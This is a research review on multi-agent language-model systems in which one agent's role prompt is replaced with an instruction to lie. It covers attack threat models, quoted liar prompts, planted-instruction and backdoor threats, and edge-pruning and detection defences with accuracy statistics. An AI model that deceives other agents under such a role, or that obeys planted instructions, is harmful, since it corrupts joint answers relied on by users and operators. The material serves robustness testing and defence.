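# Multi-agent language-model systems with a lying member: robustness and detection

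## Role prompts in multi-agent systems and what a liar role changes

A multi-agent language-model system is a group of language models that exchange messages and produce one joint answer. Developers build these systems because several models, each handling a different part of a problem or approaching it differently, can solve problems that a single model gets wrong. The system relies on every member roughly following its instructions. Suppose someone replaces one member's instructions with an order to lie, and the other members keep reading its messages without being told of the change. How much worse does the joint answer get, and can anyone identify the liar from what it writes?

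### One question through five agents

In this literature, an agent is a language model with its own system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before any task. Some agents also have a memory and tools, such as web search or a code interpreter. *Cut the Crap* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) divides an agent into a base model, a role, a state (whatever has built up from earlier exchanges) and a set of plugins. The role, also called the persona, is the part of the system prompt that describes who the agent is and what it should do. Several agents can run on the same model and differ only in their roles.

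Suppose five agents must decide whether 2,021 is a prime number. (It isn't, because 43 × 47 = 2,021.) The agents have roles used by Zhang and colleagues: a mathematician, a programmer, a knowledge expert, a historian and a critic. In each round, every agent writes one short message with an answer and some reasoning. In the second round, the agents can read the first round's output and revise their answers. Zhang and colleagues ran two rounds for mathematics and general knowledge and four for programming tasks.

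A system's topology is the pattern of who reads whose messages. Researchers draw it as a graph with agents as nodes and message channels as edges. In a chain, the mathematician's message goes to the programmer, the programmer's to the knowledge expert, and so on down to the critic, whose answer counts as the system's. In a star, one agent hands the question to the other four, collects their replies and decides. In a complete graph, every pair of agents shares a channel. Zhang and colleagues make each of those channels one-way because their agents answer in sequence. The first agent reads nobody, and the fifth reads all four before it. Their five agents therefore have ten channels, compared with four in the chain. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also studies a fully connected arrangement, which it calls flat,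 in which both members of each pair read each other. A designer can also remove a channel so that one agent no longer reads another, which is called edge pruning.

An aggregator then turns the five answers into one. It may be a majority vote, a judge, or a final agent that reads everything and writes the conclusion. If four agents answer "no" and the historian answers "yes" because it stopped testing divisors at 41, a majority vote returns "no". If the agents answer in a chain with the historian last, the system returns "yes" unless the earlier messages correct its mistake.

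### The liar role

A liar role instructs an agent to give wrong answers and mislead the others. Zhang and colleagues wrote one to test AgentPrune, their method for removing channels between agents. Their prompt opens with "You are a liar who only tell lies" and asks for a wrong answer with a false analysis, whatever the other agents write. The liar's message follows the same format and length limit as the others. One randomly chosen agent gets this prompt. The rest are honest agents, meaning only that they keep their intended roles, so they can also give wrong answers.

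A liar's "yes" to the question about 2,021 is identical to the historian's but has a different source. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) separates three sources of falsehood. An agent can make something up. It can also give false information "in good faith", as when a model whose training ended before the 2022 World Cup names France as the reigning football champion. That model is playing a truthful assistant, and the error comes from its weights, the numbers set during training. Finally, an agent can play a deceptive character, and then the falsehood comes from the role. Shanahan and colleagues deny that a model literally has beliefs or intentions in any of these cases. A "belief held by the model" is shorthand for information in the weights that comes out when the model plays a truthful part.

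Asking the same question repeatedly can help distinguish the sources of a false answer. A made-up answer varies when it is regenerated many times, while an error from the weights stays much the same. A role-played deception may stay the same too, but Shanahan and colleagues expect it to differ between contexts. In their example, a dishonest car dealer has to mislead one buyer about a car's age and another about its mileage, so anyone who plays both buyers in turn can expose the dealer. That check would probably do little against a liar that gives everybody the same wrong answer. A more direct check is to ask the same model without the liar role and see whether it answers "43 × 47", but this requires access to the agent's set-up, which the other agents don't have. The paper dates from May 2023 and concerns base models, before the further training that turns them into assistants. Shanahan and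 colleagues call the effect of that training on their account unclear, so for current agents these are hypotheses to test.

### Faults that resemble a replaced role

Role replacement changes only one agent's instructions, not the weights, the channels or the incoming data. Other faults can produce the same wrong message but need different remedies.

*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks on multi-agent systems, represents a system as a function $\mathcal{M}(q, O, T, p)$ of a query $q$, the observations $O$ that agents collect from tools and documents, their tools $T$ and their system prompts $p$. An attacker who compromises agent $j$ changes $p_j$ to $p_j + \delta_j$, where $\delta_j$ is a set of malicious instructions, and leaves the other prompts unchanged. An attacker who plants an instruction $x$ in the data changes $O$ to $O \oplus x$ and leaves every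 system prompt unchanged. TAMAS therefore adds instructions to a compromised agent's existing role, whereas AgentPrune's liar prompt replaces the old role with a new one.

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) studies planted instructions, where the attacker controls content that an agent reads but none of the agents. In a six-agent pipeline for financial documents, instructions hidden in tool outputs led an agent to act outside its permitted scope in 43% of attempts. One defence, which attaches a cryptographic signature to every message, cut the success rate of instructions injected between agents from 31% to 2.8%. Signatures work well against forged or injected messages because they prove who sent a message. They give no protection against an agent whose role has been replaced with a liar's, because that agent signs its own messages with a valid key.

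A fault can come from the agent itself or from changes to its messages in transit, and Huang and colleagues built a tool to simulate each. AutoTransform uses a language model to rewrite an agent's profile into a faulty version that keeps the agent's original function. AutoInject leaves the agent unchanged and corrupts its outgoing messages, by default a fifth of the lines or sentences in each. In both cases the other agents receive bad messages from the same sender, but with AutoInject the sender is honest, so replacing it with a fresh copy doesn't fix the fault.

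An agent may lie because of its model's weights. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (2025), a survey by Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, lists backdoors in a model's parameters and poisoned training among the threats to agent systems. An agent compromised this way can have a normal system prompt, so restoring the original prompt doesn't fix it. If the agent lies because its role prompt was replaced, restoring the original removes the cause, although false statements may remain in the other agents' memories.

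### What a threat model has to fix

A threat model specifies what the adversary in an experiment can do, and accuracy figures from two studies are hard to compare unless their threat models agree. Threat models often differ in the number of adversaries. Zhang and colleagues use one, while Kavathekar and colleagues also test pairs that contradict each other and groups that collude. In *MA-Mesh*, Lee, Kim and Woo (2026) run separate attacks on the role prompt, the task prompt and the output. They target each agent independently with a probability of 20%, so the number of adversaries varies from run to run.

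A liar's position in the system can matter as much as the number of liars. If the liar is placed at random in a five-agent chain, it has a one in five chance of being the last agent, whose answer is the system's answer. Huang and colleagues instead choose a fixed agent to be faulty in each system, such as the coder in one and a debater in another. They never choose the agent that writes the final result, so their results don't cover a lying judge.

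Experiments also differ in what the attacker and the honest agents know. The attacker in TAMAS knows the agents' roles and tools but has no details of the underlying models. A liar that writes late in a round has also read the earlier answers. Huang and colleagues do not tell the honest agents that a faulty one is present, and an experiment that warned them would measure something different.

If a system tunes itself, it matters when the liar joins. AgentPrune, for instance, learns from its first few queries which channels to keep. The tuning can respond to a liar that is present for those queries, but if the liar joins later, the system has already been tuned on honest agents.

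### A majority vote with liars in it

The simplest case makes a useful yardstick. Five agents answer yes/no questions, each is right 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and the majority decides. The group is right whenever at least three agents are:

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.8^{k}\,0.2^{5-k} = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 = 0.942$$

If one agent is always wrong, at least three of the other four must be right for the majority to be right, which happens with probability $4(0.8^3)(0.2) + 0.8^4 = 0.819$. With two such agents, all three honest ones must be right, which happens with probability $0.8^3 = 0.512$. With three, the liars are the majority, so the group is never right.

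| Agents always wrong | Majority vote | Vote after removing them (ties by coin) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| 1 | 81.9% | 89.6% |
| 2 | 51.2% | 89.6% |
| 3 | 0% | 80.0% |

A single agent would be right 80% of the time, so one liar removes nearly all the benefit of having five agents, and a second makes the group much less accurate than any honest member. The last column shows that a perfect detector would raise accuracy by about 8 percentage points against one liar and 38 against two. Formal limits on how many dishonest members a group can tolerate start from counts like these.

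A lying agent also lowers the group's accuracy more than a random one does. With four honest agents, the fifth vote decides the outcome only when the others split two against two, which happens on 15.4% of questions. A fifth agent that flipped a coin would let the group get half of those questions right, for an overall accuracy of 89.6%, while a liar makes the group get all of them wrong.

Real agents break these assumptions, and the effects don't all go in the same direction. To be wrong on every yes/no question, a liar must know the right answer every time. If it runs on the same 80%-accurate model as the others and reverses its own conclusion, it will be right by accident on a fifth of the questions, and the group's accuracy will be 85.0%. Some agents also fail to lie. Huang and colleagues found that agents with rewritten profiles did not always produce errors; those running on GPT-3.5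 tended to lose track of the task as the conversation grew and to follow the other agents' corrections. GPT-4o kept to the faulty role more reliably, so a better model can be more harmful to the group as a liar.

The agents' errors are also not independent, because the agents in AgentPrune's experiments share a model and read each other's messages. If five agents were always right or wrong on the same questions, the group would score 80% with no liar, one or two, because the honest agents would vote as a block. Shared errors therefore lower the group's starting accuracy but keep a single liar from changing the vote. Reading each other's messages makes a persuasive liar more harmful. If a liar's messages lower each honest agent's accuracy from 80% to 70%, the group falls to 65.2%, more than twice the damage that the liar's vote does alone. Yes/no questions are a hard case for the group because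 all wrong answers are the same, whereas with four options honest agents' mistakes can be split among different answers.

### Measuring damage and detection

Clean accuracy is the accuracy when all agents are honest, which is 94.2% in the example. The accuracy drop is clean accuracy minus the accuracy with the adversary present, which is 12.3 percentage points for one liar. Some papers instead report the drop as a percentage of clean accuracy, which here would be 13%.

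Attack success rate is the share of cases in which the adversary gets the result it was set up to get, so it depends on how a study defines that result. In the example, one could report from the same experiment that the group is wrong on 18.1% of questions, or that the liar flipped 13.0% of the answers that would have been right. Paul and Nandy count actions outside an agent's permitted scope. In TAMAS, an attack succeeds only if the malicious action goes through, so collusion does not count if one agent does its part but its partner fails.

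A detector that flags compromised agents can miss a liar or wrongly flag an honest agent. Recall is the share of compromised agents that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged agents that are compromised. A detector that flags too many agents can still have high recall, since flagging every agent guarantees 100%. Lee and colleagues give such over-flagging as the reason a rival method sometimes had higher recall than theirs despite lower task accuracy.

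When liars are rare, a larger share of a detector's flags are also false. If a detector catches 90% of liars and wrongly flags 10% of honest agents, 69% of its flags are correct in five-agent groups with exactly one liar. If only one group in a hundred contains a liar, fewer than 2% are correct. Experiments that put an adversary into every run therefore provide little evidence of how reliable a detector's flags would be when liars are rare.

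### Declared identity and output quality

A detector can look for a lying agent using either declared identity or output-quality signals. Declared identity is an agent's role text, name and self-description. An output-quality signal is a measure of the agent's answers, such as their correctness, a judge's rating or their effect on the group's result.

A router, the component that decides which agent receives a task, can rely on declared identity and send arithmetic to the agent labelled "mathematician". But the label normally stays the same after an attack. An attacker can replace an agent's system prompt while leaving its name, position in the topology and tool permissions unchanged, and the other agents see the name on each message but not the prompt behind it. AutoTransform also preserves the agent's function. Asking the agent about its role doesn't solve the problem, because an agent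 instructed to mislead the others can lie about that too.

The role text can still serve as a standard for judging an agent's output. Lee and colleagues have agents check each other's outputs against the requirements of the assigned role. This works only if the role description comes from a copy that the attacker has not edited.

Evidence from outputs builds up slowly. In the five-agent example with one liar that is always wrong, one wrong answer raises the probability that an agent is the liar from 20% to 56%. Two in a row raise it to 86% and three to 97%, while one right answer clears the agent. If the liar is right a fifth of the time, the first wrong answer raises the probability only to 50%, and a right answer no longer clears the agent. These calculations also assume that someone can mark the answers. A system in use has no answer key, so it has to rely on a judge's rating or on agreement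 with the other agents, and both can be wrong on the same questions that the agents get wrong.

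## Accuracy tests with one agent turned into a liar

The most direct way to measure a liar's effect is to run a benchmark with honest agents, change one agent's instructions so that it lies, and run the benchmark again. Most published results of this kind come from research that is mainly about choosing a topology automatically. Researchers who build a system that learns which agents should read each other's messages can add a liar to test whether the system learns to cut it off. Their papers usually give this test one chart and a paragraph, and mostly use MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions on general knowledge.

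### GPTSwarm's lying agents

Zhuge, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *GPTSwarm*, mixed truthful and lying agents in equal numbers, from one to seven of each, all running on GPT-4 Turbo. Every agent had the same system prompt, which describes "a knowledgeable expert in question answering" and allows only a one-letter reply. In the task message, truthful agents received only the question, while lying agents received it after the words "Answer a lie to the following question".

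The liars in GPTSwarm's MMLU test couldn't argue for their answers, because the agents passed each other only the letters A to D. Zhang and colleagues found this when they reused GPTSwarm's code for the AgentPrune comparisons. They changed the code so that agents also passed their reasoning, which lets a liar argue for a wrong answer.

GPTSwarm chose its answer by majority vote. With three honest agents and three liars, the vote is tied whenever the honest agents agree on the right letter and the liars agree on a wrong one. The system therefore has to take votes away from the liars, which it can do by removing edges. Zhuge and colleagues list 36 adjustable edges for six agents. Thirty of them link ordered pairs of agents, and the other six run from the agents to the vote, one for each agent. An agent that loses all its outgoing edges has no vote and can't pass its output to other agents.

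After training, accuracy returned to roughly the level of a single truthful agent, which was the target. Zhuge and colleagues think it rose no further because the truthful agents all had identical prompts. When they gave seven truthful agents different roles, the group beat the single agent by about 2 points.

On the system with three agents of each kind, GPTSwarm scored 83.0% and an ordinary debate scored 57.5%. DyLAN, which rates agents one by one and drops the lowest, scored 83.7%. Its lead over GPTSwarm is one question out of 153, and it cost about $121 to train and run, compared with GPTSwarm's $7. The two methods also faced different adversaries, because DyLAN's were told only to pretend to be non-experts who "can provide wrong answers".

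*The Society of HiveMind* (2025) repeats the test with its own method of training the edges. Untrained groups mostly lost 10–15% in performance, while trained ones stayed stable. The results were similar when nonsensical roles such as "blue banana" replaced specialist roles such as "mathematician". The nonsensical roles didn't tell agents to lie, so some of the damage that training repairs may come from useless prompts rather than deception.

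### How a system learns which edges to keep

Thirty-six edges allow $2^{36}$ combinations, nearly 69 billion, so GPTSwarm can't try them all. It gives each edge a probability $\theta$ of being present and adjusts the probabilities by trial and error:

1. Draw a graph by including each edge with its current probability, skipping any edge that would create a loop.
2. Run the agents over that graph on a question with a known answer.
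3. Score the run 1 if the vote is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. Shift the probabilities towards the graphs that scored 1, and start again.

Zhuge and colleagues write the goal as finding the $\theta$ that maximises the expected score $\mathbb{E}_{G\sim D_\theta}[u(G)]$, where $D_\theta$ is the distribution from which the system draws graphs and $u(G)$ is the score of graph $G$. They estimate the direction of improvement with REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992:

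$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[u(G)] \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} u(G_i)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(G_i)$$

Here $M$ is the number of graphs per step and $p_\theta(G_i)$ is the probability of drawing graph $G_i$. The formula requires only the final score of each run, so there is no need to differentiate through a language model. GPTSwarm drew four graphs per step for 200 steps, or 800 runs in total. *Behavioral Probes for Information Flow in LLM Swarms* (2026) still uses the same objective and gradient.

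It helps to follow a single edge. Let $u_1$ be the system's accuracy when the edge is present and $u_0$ its accuracy when the edge is absent. GPTSwarm stores each probability as a logit, a number that can take any value and that a fixed function converts to a probability. If each edge is drawn independently, the expected gradient for the logit is

$$\theta(1-\theta)(u_1-u_0).$$

Suppose a liar's edge to the vote lowers accuracy from 80% to 50%. At the starting probability of 0.5, the gradient is $0.25\times(-0.30)=-0.075$, and the probability falls. A single run is a poor guide, however, since its contribution has a standard deviation of about 0.40, more than five times the signal. Averaged over 800 runs, the standard error is 0.014 and the signal is obvious. Over ten runs the standard error is about 0.125, which swamps it. (The probabilities move during real training, so this is only a rough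 guide to how many runs a system needs.)

The same expression explains a detail in *Active Learning for Communication Structure Optimization in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). In its example of a graph trained on MMLU with adversarial agents present, the normal agents no longer read the adversaries, but some adversaries still read other agents. The paper cites a limited training budget, but the REINFORCE gradient also provides a simpler reason. Once nobody reads a liar and it has no vote, the messages it receives can't affect the answer, so $u_1=u_0$ for every edge into the liar and the gradient is zero however long training lasts.

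Later papers that run GPTSwarm as a comparison change its settings. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Efficiency Methods for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) starts edge probabilities at about 0.9 for edges in the original topology and 0.1 for the rest. *Differentiable Mixture-of-Agents Incentivizes Swarm Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2026) starts them all at 0.1, allows 40 to 80 training queries, and runs all its comparison methods on the newer model gpt-oss-120b. At either value, $\theta(1-\theta)$ is 0.09 instead of 0.25, so the first push against a liar's edge is about a third as strong. A "GPTSwarm" score in a newer paper may therefore reflect different training settings from the 2024 run that removed the liars.

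### AgentPrune's masks and low-rank term

AgentPrune learns edges in much the same way but treats two kinds separately: spatial edges, which carry messages within a round, and temporal edges, which carry them into the next round. Each kind has a mask, a matrix $\mathbf{S}$ with one number per edge. In simplified notation, the policy gradient that Zhang and colleagues use is

$$\nabla_{\mathbf{S}}\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(\mathcal{G})] \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\phi(\mathcal{G}_k)\,\nabla_{\mathbf{S}}\log p_{\mathbf{S}}(\mathcal{G}_k)$$

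where $\mathcal{G}_k$ is a sampled pair of spatial and temporal graphs and $\phi$ measures the quality of the system's answer. In the paper, $p_{\mathbf{S}}(\mathcal{G}_k)$ is the product of the mask entries for the edges that the graph contains, with no factor for the edges it leaves out. Taken literally, a right answer raises the entries of the edges that took part and leaves the others alone. A liar's entries would then rise more slowly than the rest without ever falling. That is enough for AgentPrune's purposes, because it next ranks the entries, deletes the lowest $p\%$ of edges and keeps the remaining graph for all later questions.

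The second part of the objective favours masks of low rank. The rank of a matrix is, loosely, the number of independent patterns among its rows. Minimising it directly is computationally intractable, so Zhang and colleagues minimise the nuclear norm $\|\mathbf{S}\|_*$, the sum of the matrix's singular values:

$$\min_{\mathbf{S}^{\mathcal{S}},\,\mathbf{S}^{\mathcal{T}}}\ \sum_{\mathcal{X}\in\{\mathcal{S},\mathcal{T}\}}\|\mathbf{S}^{\mathcal{X}}\|_*\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\mathbf{A}^{\mathcal{X}}-\mathbf{S}^{\mathcal{X}}\|_F\le\delta$$

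The superscripts $\mathcal{S}$ and $\mathcal{T}$ stand for spatial and temporal. $\mathbf{A}$ is the original topology, and the constraint keeps the mask within a distance $\delta$ of $\mathbf{A}$.

A small example shows why this could help against a liar. Take five agents that each read all five messages from the previous round, including their own. The mask is a 5 × 5 matrix of ones, with a nuclear norm of 5. Deleting all five of one agent's outgoing edges lowers the norm to $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5. Deleting five scattered edges, one per sender and one per reader, raises it to 8. The low-rank term therefore favors cutting off one agent completely over deleting scattered edges. The norm falls by the same amount if that agent is honest, so the choice of which agent to remove depends on the accuracy term.

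Removing the low-rank term lowered AgentPrune's score by 0.1 points on MMLU and 1.1 on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. Those runs had no adversary, so it is hard to say how much the term contributes against liars.

Besides using the liar prompt, Zhang and colleagues replaced one agent's language model with a program that outputs incoherent text, to test whether the system could cope with noise. Under the liar prompt, the accuracy of a complete graph on MMLU fell 4.7 points, from 83.1% to 78.4%. With AgentPrune, it fell only 0.8 points, from 84.7% to 83.9%. AutoGen, a framework for building agent conversations, and DyLAN lost between 3.2% and 6.2%. GPTSwarm gained little from AgentPrune because it already resisted the attack.

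The chain did worst, with a drop of up to 20.8%. A large part of this probably comes from the one run in five in which the liar is last and gives the chain's answer. If the liar is always wrong in last place and harmless in every other position, a chain with an accuracy of 82.35% without a liar loses about 16.5 points. Adding a separate agent to write the final answer would remove most of that loss without any learning.

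The AgentPrune comparison also needs a control in which edges are removed at random from a graph that includes a liar. In an earlier experiment with four honest GPT-3.5 agents, Zhang and colleagues removed 10–30% of the edges at random, and MMLU accuracy rose by up to 2.83%, so pruning can evidently help even when no agent is lying. On the complete graph, AgentPrune added 1.6 points with honest agents and 5.5 with a liar present. Part of the 5.5 may therefore have nothing to do with the liar, and the control would show how much.

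Pruning also cuts off honest agents, because the mask measures how useful an agent's messages are rather than whether the agent is lying. In one example graph, trained on MMLU with ordinary roles, the psychologist had no outgoing edges after pruning, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as a sign that the role was of limited use.

### G-Designer builds the graph from profiles

GPTSwarm and AgentPrune learn numbers attached to particular edges. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *G-Designer*, instead train a network that draws a graph from a description of the agents and the task. (The first two authors also led the work on AgentPrune.)

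A small text-embedding model converts each agent's role and descriptions of its base model and tools into a vector of 384 numbers. It does the same for the task, which becomes an extra node connected to every agent. A graph neural network then mixes these vectors along a chain, the starting topology. For each pair of agents, a decoder uses their vectors and the task's to calculate the probability of an edge between them. A final step makes the graph sparser, again with a nuclear norm, while keeping it close to the starting chain. The network is trained by policy gradient on 40 or 80 queries and then generates a graph for each new question. For an easy programming task, it kept only two of the five agents.

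Zhang and colleagues attacked the system prompt of one of five agents. G-Designer's accuracy on MMLU fell from 84.5% to 84.2%. Fixed structures such as the chain and the complete graph lost up to 11.0 points, AutoGen lost 9.9, DyLAN 6.2 and GPTSwarm 0.3. The chain lost less here than in the AgentPrune tests, which fits the explanation based on the liar's position, because a separate summariser writes the final answer in the G-Designer experiments.

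Zhang and colleagues credit node optimisation, which rewrites the agents' prompts, for GPTSwarm's resistance. Zhuge and colleagues, however, had removed their liars by edge optimisation alone.

G-Designer's abstract gives only the 0.3-point drop on MMLU. On GSM8K the drop was 2.5 points. Both appear in an ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time:

| Version of G-Designer | MMLU, clean → attacked | GSM8K, clean → attacked |
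|---|---|---|
| Complete | 84.5 → 84.2 | 95.0 → 92.5 |
| Without the thinning term | 84.1 → 83.2 | 94.4 → 90.7 |
| Without the starting chain | 84.0 → 83.8 | 94.7 → 92.0 |
| Without the role encoder | 83.2 → 82.4 | 92.8 → 87.4 |
| Without the task node | 81.3 → 82.0 | 90.3 → 87.7 |

The thinning term does seem to help, at least on GSM8K, where the drop in accuracy grows from 2.5 to 3.7 points without it. In the last row, which leaves out the task node, MMLU accuracy rose by 0.7 points when one agent was under attack. A liar is unlikely to improve the group, so the rise is most likely due to chance. It is more than twice the size of the 0.3-point drop in the abstract, which suggests that these figures are not very precise.

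### The same systems in a later comparison

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) retested several of these systems alongside their own, *OFA-MAS*, a single model that designs topologies for all kinds of task. It builds a graph one agent at a time, choosing a role from a common pool and then predicting which existing agents the new agent should read.

In the robustness test, a malicious prompt replaced a key role such as the knowledgeable expert. OFA-MAS's accuracy on MMLU fell from 89.54% to 87.58%. Li and colleagues report this 1.96-point drop as a 2.2% degradation, which is relative to the starting accuracy. They also report drops of 4.4% for G-Designer and 5.6% for AgentPrune. If these are relative too, the drops are about 3.8 and 4.8 points.

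| System | Accuracy drop in its own paper | Accuracy drop in the OFA-MAS comparison |
|---|---|---|
| AgentPrune | 0.8 points | about 4.8 points |
| G-Designer | 0.3 points | about 3.8 points |
| OFA-MAS | – | 1.96 points |

One reason for the gap may be the choice of target. The AgentPrune experiments attacked a random agent, while Li and colleagues attacked an important one. In AgentPrune's example graphs for MMLU, the knowledge expert keeps many outgoing edges after pruning because its facts are useful to the other agents. A liar in that role would reach many agents at once, so a topology trained on honest agents could be more fragile than an untrained one if the attacker takes over an agent that kept many outgoing edges.

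Tuning may be another reason, since researchers know their own system best, and in each of these papers the new system has the smallest drop or ties for it. AutoGen is a useful check because neither team that tested it against a liar had built it. It lost 9.9 points in the G-Designer tests and no more than 6.2% in the AgentPrune tests, even though the two teams shared members and both used MMLU with one of five agents under attack. Details of the set-up can evidently produce differences of about four points.

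### A drop of three questions

The size of the test set matters as well. Zhuge and colleagues used the first 10% of MMLU's validation questions, which they put at 153. Li and colleagues almost certainly used the same number, since OFA-MAS's scores of 89.54% without the liar and 87.58% with it match 137 and 134 right answers out of 153. Nearly all of their other MMLU scores also correspond to whole numbers of right answers out of 153. OFA-MAS therefore answered three fewer questions correctly with the liar, the same drop as when one of the designer's components was removed and every agent was honest.

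The standard error of an accuracy $\hat{p}$ measured on $n$ questions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.8954\times0.1046}{153}}\approx0.025,$$

or 2.5 points. If the clean and attacked runs were independent samples, the standard error of the drop would be 3.6 points, and a 95% interval would run from a gain of 5 points to a loss of 9. The two results for G-Designer, 0.3 points and about 3.8, would also be compatible on this calculation.

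The runs are not independent, however, because the system answers the same questions in both. McNemar's test, which is designed for paired results, counts only the questions whose result changed, with $b$ going from right to wrong and $c$ from wrong to right. If the liar had no effect, a change would be equally likely in either direction. The published scores give $b-c=3$ but not $b$ and $c$ separately, so the table shows several possibilities.

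| Right to wrong ($b$) | Wrong to right ($c$) | Net loss | Two-sided $p$-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 0.51 |
| 13 | 10 | 3 | 0.68 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 0.03 |
| 12 | 3 | 9 | 0.04 |

A net loss of three questions is not close to significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, however many questions changed in each direction. A net loss of six, roughly what Li and colleagues report for G-Designer, is significant only if no question changed from wrong to right. The claim that OFA-MAS is more robust than G-Designer is harder still to establish, because it rests on a difference of about three questions between two noisy drops.

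A paired test could still rule out a large effect. If the liar turned three right answers into wrong ones and changed nothing else, a 95% interval would put the true loss below 6 points, which is good evidence against a collapse like the one in the chain. With 13 losses and 10 gains, the net loss would be the same but the interval's upper limit would be about 8 points. Publishing $b$ and $c$ would therefore be much more informative than publishing only the two accuracies.

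Even a significant difference between one clean run and one attacked run may not be due to the liar, because two clean runs would also differ on some questions. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, and the AgentPrune and G-Designer experiments set the sampling temperature to 1, which allows plenty of variation. The comparison therefore needs several clean runs and several attacked ones, preferably with the topology retrained from scratch and the liar in a different position each time.

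The test also needs more questions. If 10% of answers change between runs, detecting a 2-point drop four times out of five takes about 2,000 questions. MMLU's whole validation set has only about 1,530, estimated from the 153 questions that make up a tenth of it. G-Designer's 84.5% and 84.2% differ by less than half a question out of 153, and neither matches a whole number of right answers, so they must be averages over several runs or come from a different set.

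### Can the defence read the liar's label?

A system that cuts off the liar may have learned that the agent's messages lead to wrong answers, or it may have had access to a profile that contains the word "liar". Only the first would help against an agent whose stated role can't be trusted. Unlike the classifiers in a later section, these systems don't inspect individual messages for lies, so what they can respond to depends on what goes into the graph and when the liar arrives.

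| System | What determines the edges | Role text as input? | Liar present in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTSwarm | A learned probability for each edge | No | Yes |
| AgentPrune | A learned mask entry for each edge | No | Yes, if the attack covers the first queries |
| G-Designer | A network applied to profiles and the task | Yes | Apparently |
| OFA-MAS | A network applied to role descriptions and the task | Yes | Not in the training that the paper describes |

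GPTSwarm provides the cleanest evidence that results alone are enough to teach a system to ignore liars, because its edge probabilities don't take text as input and its liars and truthful agents share a system prompt. The conditions were favorable, though. Training took 800 runs on questions with known answers, and the same agents lied throughout. The learned probabilities are also tied to positions in the graph. If an honest agent later replaced a liar, the others would still ignore it, and if a trusted agent began lying after training, they would keep reading it.

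AgentPrune's masks also take no role text as input, so they can detect a liar only from results. It is unclear from the description of the attack whether the liar was present while the masks trained. Even if it was, the 5 or 10 queries used for short tasks give a weak signal unless the system samples many graphs per query. If it arrived later, the small drop in accuracy must come from the sparser graph.

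Zhang and colleagues define an agent's system prompt as its role plus its accumulated state, and G-Designer feeds the role text to its encoder. An attack on the system prompt should therefore change the encoder's input, unless the designer works from a separate copy. This is consistent with their explanation that the system is resilient because its agent encoding can detect malicious inputs during optimisation and prune the corresponding edges.

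The ablation is consistent with this account. Without the role encoder, the drop on GSM8K grows from 2.5 points to 5.4, the largest change in the table. But the drop may also grow because, without profiles, the network has less information about the honest agents and is worse at choosing which of them should check the others' work. The clean scores fall too, so the encoder is useful even when no agent is lying.

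If the encoder reads the attacked prompt, its success has little practical value. An operator who can read an agent's current system prompt can compare it with the stored original and find the replacement without a neural network. If the operator can't read the current prompt, the encoder has to work from the original profile, which still describes a mathematician, so the liar keeps the place in the graph that a mathematician would get.

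For OFA-MAS, the second case seems more likely. Its designer encodes role descriptions, and its three training stages use standard topologies, examples written by a language model, and graphs that worked well on real tasks. Li and colleagues describe no adversary in any stage. A designer trained this way could not have learned from a liar's bad results, and if its input still describes the liar as a "knowledgeable expert", it has no basis for isolating that agent. The 1.96-point drop would then reflect the other agents' ability to ignore bad advice, which is useful but different from detection.

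Two runs would show whether a system prunes an agent for its label or its behaviour. In the first, an agent would lie while the designer receives its original profile. In the second, an agent would work honestly while the designer receives a liar's profile. Pruning only in the first run would mean the system responds to bad answers, and pruning only in the second would mean it responds to the label. The "blue banana" test in *The Society of HiveMind* doesn't separate the two, because the agent itself receives the nonsensical role, so its behaviour can change along with its label.

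## Experiments on systems with divided roles or layers

In the accuracy tests so far, most agents answered the same question, so the honest answers could outnumber a liar's. Many practical systems divide the work instead. For example, one agent plans a program, another writes it and a third tests it. If the coder lies, no other coder can outvote it, and the system depends on a later agent noticing the fault.

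### One faulty agent in six systems

Huang and colleagues made one working agent faulty in each of six existing systems, and ran the systems on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Some of the systems are linear, with the agents in a chain. Others are flat, where all agents read each other's output, or hierarchical, where a higher-level agent such as a judge receives the work of agents below it.

| Structure | Systems | Faulty agent | Average drop (points) |
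|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | MAD, AgentVerse | A debater; the solver | 5.51 |
| Flat | Camel, SPP | The assistant; the programmer | 10.54 |
| Linear | MetaGPT, Self-collaboration | The coder in both | 23.72 |

The four tasks, each scored from 0 to 100, were 164 Python problems, 50 arithmetic questions with hidden traps, 100 ambiguous sentences to translate, and 80 pairs of chatbot answers to judge as human raters had. Programming scores fell most, by an average of 22.56 points, followed by arithmetic at 9.89. Scores for judging (5.42) and translation (4.70) fell much less, probably because one wrong line can make a whole program fail, while one poor phrase lowers a translation's score only a little.

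Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchical systems' lead to the agent at the top, which sees several versions of the answer. The judge in MAD, a debate system, can compare the faulty debater's answer with another debater's, while the tester in Self-collaboration receives only one program. If they are right, duplicated work protects the system, and a manager who received only one coder's report would be no better off than the tester. The experiment doesn't include a hierarchy like that, so it can't separate the effect of duplicated work from the effect of hierarchy itself.

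The ranking was the same for both models and both ways of making an agent faulty, but the size of the gaps is less certain. The paper tested only two systems per structure. Self-collaboration and SPP, neither of which is hierarchical, ran only the programming task, where faulty agents do the most damage. The paper's conclusion also gives drops of 12.1% and 9.2% for hierarchical systems, while its abstract gives 5.5%.

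A faulty agent may do more harm if it gives the orders. Camel, in which a "user" agent directs an "assistant" agent, scored 29.3 on programming with a faulty assistant and 25.3 with a faulty user. MetaGPT scored 26.8 with a faulty coder and 22.0 with a faulty product manager. Each difference amounts to only seven or eight problems out of 164.

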